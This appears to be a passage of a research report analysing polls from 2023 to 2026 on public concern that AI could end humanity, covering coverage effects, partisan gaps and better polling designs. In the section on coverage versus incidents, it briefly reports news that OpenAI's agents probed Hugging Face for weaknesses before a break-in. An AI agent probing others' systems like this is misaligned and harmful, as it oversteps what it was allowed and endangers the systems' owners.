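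Concern was three points lower in YouGov's November poll (2023) than in April, even though the extinction statement came out between the two polls. MarketingProfs reports that concern had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024. The recovery to 45% in YouGov's spring poll (2026) is too large to be sampling error alone, but it only brought concern back to where it started.

British data from 2023 show no rise either. During the week of the summit, 18% of Britons said they thought first of the risk to humanity's survival when AI came up, while 50% thought first of everyday matters such as jobs. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* describes these figures as essentially unchanged since the previous poll.

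So three repeated measures that span the coverage of 2023 show no clear increase in concern. In the United States, though, YouGov first asked its question, and the Observatory ran its second survey, after the open letter had made news. Coverage could have raised concern in March 2023 and then only kept it at that level.

Attitudes towards the pause may have changed more quickly. In the poll of 3 April, 69% supported a six-month pause. About a week later, support was 61% among people who read the same wording. The effect of the letter may have been fading, but YouGov had also changed the questions it asked beforehand. The second poll randomly assigned people to one of three versions of the pause question. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the signatories' fears, and 60% with both those fears and the critics' reply. With about 330 people per version, the differences between versions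 could all be chance.

### Why concern recovered in 2025

Extinction coverage does not obviously explain the recovery, because people became gloomier about AI in general at the same time. YouGov (2025) found that concern about extinction rose by six points between March and June 2025. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on society rose by seven, to 47%. The shares very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology and the loss of human creativity each rose by five. If stories about extinction had driven the change, concern about extinction should have risen more than the other measures.

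The national totals also obscure large changes within age groups. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over. Three years later the figures were 43% and 44%. Each group contains at most a few hundred people, but chance is unlikely to explain changes this big. Coverage that pushed everyone in the same direction could not have produced them. Perhaps older people heard more about the danger from the news while younger people got used to the technology, but the pollsters didn't ask people where their concern came from.

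The Observatory's measure doubled between April 2023 and its latest survey, while YouGov's barely changed between April 2023 and April 2026. Both results can be right, because repeated stories can make people think of AI more readily when listing dangers, without making them more worried about it.

Believing that AI is likely to cause human extinction does not make people treat it as a pressing issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the survey, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI, only about 2% did both. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, close to the 6% among all voters. The title's "don't care" is too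 strong, because voters could name only two issues, and a worried voter could still put prices and health care first.

### The polls of September 2026

Between 13 and 15 September, just after Amodei's essay, the polling firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* to rate the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. At least a moderate risk was seen by 63%, including 17% who called it "almost certain", 20% significant and 26% moderate. Another 22% thought the risk was very small or nonexistent. The margin of error was 2.2 points.

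Three days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In a poll published in October, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

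Worry was widespread after the September warnings, but these results don't show that the warnings caused it. YouGov's 45% and Quinnipiac's 73% six months later aren't directly comparable, so concern did not necessarily rise by 28 points. Quinnipiac asked whether AI *could potentially threaten* human survival, which is easier to agree with than YouGov's statement that AI *will cause* the end of the human race. In YouGov's poll, 18% answered "not sure", while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Leaving those people out narrows the gap to about 20 points, and the wording could account for much of the rest.

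The *Politico* question has a similar ambiguity. A person can be almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity without expecting it to happen.

In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll repeated one question from its March poll. It found that 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed from March. If the September coverage had made people much more pessimistic about AI in every respect, this figure should have risen. But the question is about daily life, so it could easily miss a change in what people expect to happen to humanity.

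These general views had been steady before September. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey that interviewed 1,241 Americans twice, first between 17 February and 20 March and again between 16 June and 19 July. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country fell by 1.4 points, a change that could easily be chance. The share opposing new data centres in their area rose by 12.5 points, so the survey could detect a real change of opinion. The second round ended too early to capture most reactions to the Hugging Face break-in.

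### The coverage or the incidents

Few people could have known about the Hugging Face break-in except through the news, so the incident could affect national opinion only through coverage. It is unclear whether the amount and tone of the coverage mattered, or whether a brief, plain report of the same facts would have worried people just as much.

Polls that asked the same question about extinction in June, August and late September could have helped to separate the effect of the break-in from that of the warnings. A rise by August would have pointed to the break-in, and a rise only in late September to the warnings. Even then, coverage of the two would have overlapped, because on the day *Politico* published its poll, newspapers were also reporting that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the break-in.

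After months of such stories, 52% of Americans in the Quinnipiac University Poll were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. There is no earlier figure to show whether the share more concerned about autonomous agents had grown.

### People who use AI

People may also form opinions about AI by using it. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. But frequent users tend to be more positive about AI's effect on society. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month.

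These findings could be compatible. Someone impressed by what AI can do may expect large benefits and also take the possibility of catastrophe more seriously. Age could explain part of the 2023 result, since adults under 30 were much more concerned then and may have used AI more. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because people who dislike AI have a reason to avoid it.

Personal use of AI does little to explain the growing political divide, since 33% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans were heavy users in the summer of 2026.

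### Liberals and conservatives

The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. This difference is the strongest evidence against a uniform media effect, because coverage that moved everyone by a similar amount would have made conservatives more concerned too.

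In other polls, Democrats are also more worried, but the gap varies widely. The table adds a YouGov survey about technology in general, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), and *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters.

| Poll | What people said | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | Liberals 42% | Conservatives 45% | −3 |
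| YouGov, 18 February – 1 March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | Democrats 46% | Republicans 37% | 9 |
| YouGov, 31 March – 2 April 2026 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | Democrats 52% | Republicans 48% | 4 |
| YouGov, 2026 | The same | Liberals 61% | Conservatives 44% | 17 |
| *Politico*, 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | Harris voters 70% | Trump voters 60% | 10 |
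| *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September 2026 | Safety is the top priority for AI | Democrats 80% | Republicans 73% | 7 |
| YouGov, 18–21 September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | Democrats 53% | Republicans 29% | 24 |

In April 2026 the gap between the parties on extinction was only four points, which could have been due to chance. The 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives may have opened after that, or ideology may divide people more sharply than party. Liberals and Democrats overlap but are not the same group, so comparing the two gaps doesn't show which explanation is right. In the *Politico* poll, Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to call the risk "almost certain". AP reports that worries about AI cross party lines.

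Liberals may have heard more about AI than conservatives. In a summer 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 48% of Democrats said they had heard, read or seen a lot or a great deal about it, compared with 36% of Republicans. But this difference is too small to explain why conservatives' concern did not change. If concern rose in proportion to exposure, and the exposure gap between liberals and conservatives matched the gap between the parties, a 19-point rise among liberals would go with a rise of about 14 points among conservatives. The two sides may instead have seen different kinds of stories, or trusted them differently.

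Another explanation is party cues, the signals people take from politicians they support or oppose. Trump presented AI as an economic priority and dismissed warnings about extinction, which gave his supporters a reason to discount those warnings and his opponents a reason to take them seriously. *Trump and AI* found that 86% of Democrats disapproved of Trump's handling of AI policy and 4% approved. Liberals could have become more worried because they distrust the government overseeing AI, even if news about AI itself had not affected them.

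Republicans did not simply follow Trump on AI, since 77% approved of his overall performance but only 40% approved of his AI policy, and 42% were unsure about it. Nearly three-quarters put safety ahead of innovation. Flat concern among conservatives could mean either that neither the coverage nor Trump's message had any effect, or that the coverage raised their concern and Trump's message lowered it by the same amount. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving people the same warning with or without Trump's response.

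YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern in Britain during the week of the September warnings, which suggests that American party politics can't fully explain the rise in worry. The poll covered AI's impact in general, so it is only indirect evidence of worry about extinction.

### Hype, panic or honest reporting

Some critics regard the warnings as marketing, because an executive who says a product could destroy humanity is also saying that it is extremely powerful. In the *Politico* poll, 26% of Americans took this view, while about half thought the AI leaders sincerely believed their warnings. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, however, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If both polls are right, at least about a quarter of Americans don't trust these leaders but think their warnings about extinction are sincere.

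The marketing explanation fits some warnings better than others. A researcher who resigns gives up a job and gains nothing from making a former employer's product look impressive. An industry-wide slowdown would delay new products, so calling for one is an unlikely sales technique. The largest companies would benefit if a slowdown stopped smaller competitors from catching up, which is a fair reason to examine the proposal closely, but the warning could still be true even if they profited from it.

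Others object that the coverage distracts from AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of this in public opinion, but their experiments could not test whether it happens in newsrooms or legislatures.

Another criticism, reflected in Trump's dismissal of the warnings, is that the coverage spreads unjustified panic, but most poll answers don't look like panic. Hardly anyone in Jain's survey put AI among their top issues. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 47% wanted AI companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. The 17% who called the destruction of humanity "almost certain" are harder to defend if they meant it literally, since the median AI researcher in 2023 put the chance of a similar outcome at 5%.

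Defenders of the coverage argue that reporters were relaying warnings from well-informed insiders, since staff at AI companies see systems that the public does not. In their view, a resignation over safety or a chief executive's call to slow down the industry is important even if the fears behind it prove wrong. An editor who ignored such events because they might frighten people would be withholding information that readers need.

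This is a strong defence of reporting the warnings, but it does not make them representative of what insiders think. Reporters cover researchers who resign in alarm, but usually not the colleagues who disagree and stay. They can correct for this by printing survey results from AI researchers next to the individual warning. They can also say what the insider has seen, since a description of a failed safety test is stronger evidence than a general statement of fear.

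Settling this dispute requires evidence about AI systems and the people who build them, because opinion polls can't show whether the September coverage was accurate. If the coverage made people more concerned, it may have informed them of a real danger or exaggerated a small one, and the poll results would look the same either way. The reports could still have been accurate even if they changed nobody's mind.

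### Matching daily polls to coverage

Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare because most surveys are done only once. Even repeated polls are often too small to detect modest changes in opinion. Two polls that each have a margin of error of 3.8 points, like YouGov's in April 2026, can reliably detect only changes of about eight points or more. Repeated polls are also often months apart, and other news in between makes it hard to say what caused any change.

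Daily polling would be much more informative. If researchers questioned 500 new people every day, they could compare 3,500 people from the week before a surge of coverage with 3,500 from the week after. They could then reliably detect a change of a little over three percentage points, although the minimum detectable change would be slightly larger after weighting the sample to match the population. They would need to ask separately how likely people think extinction from AI is, how worried they are and how important they consider the problem, and keep the questions in the same order each day.

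They would then match the answers to a daily count of coverage, such as minutes on the evening news, front-page stories and posts in people's feeds. The count should separate stories about incidents, warnings and politicians' responses. It should also cover the outlets that liberals and conservatives follow, since a national total could hide that one group saw ten times as many stories as the other.

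Even if public concern closely tracks news coverage, the seriousness of the events could explain both. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing warnings released on quiet news days with similar warnings that compete with a hurricane or an election result. Eisensee and Strömberg used this method to study natural disasters. If warnings affect opinion less when other news reduces their coverage, the coverage itself probably matters. The comparison would need dozens of warnings, because any two could differ in other ways.

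Surveying the same people repeatedly would show whose views changed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center kept 93% of its spring participants for the summer round, so long-term panels are feasible, but its surveys did not include a question about extinction. To measure the effect of the next surge in coverage, researchers would have to add one before the surge begins.
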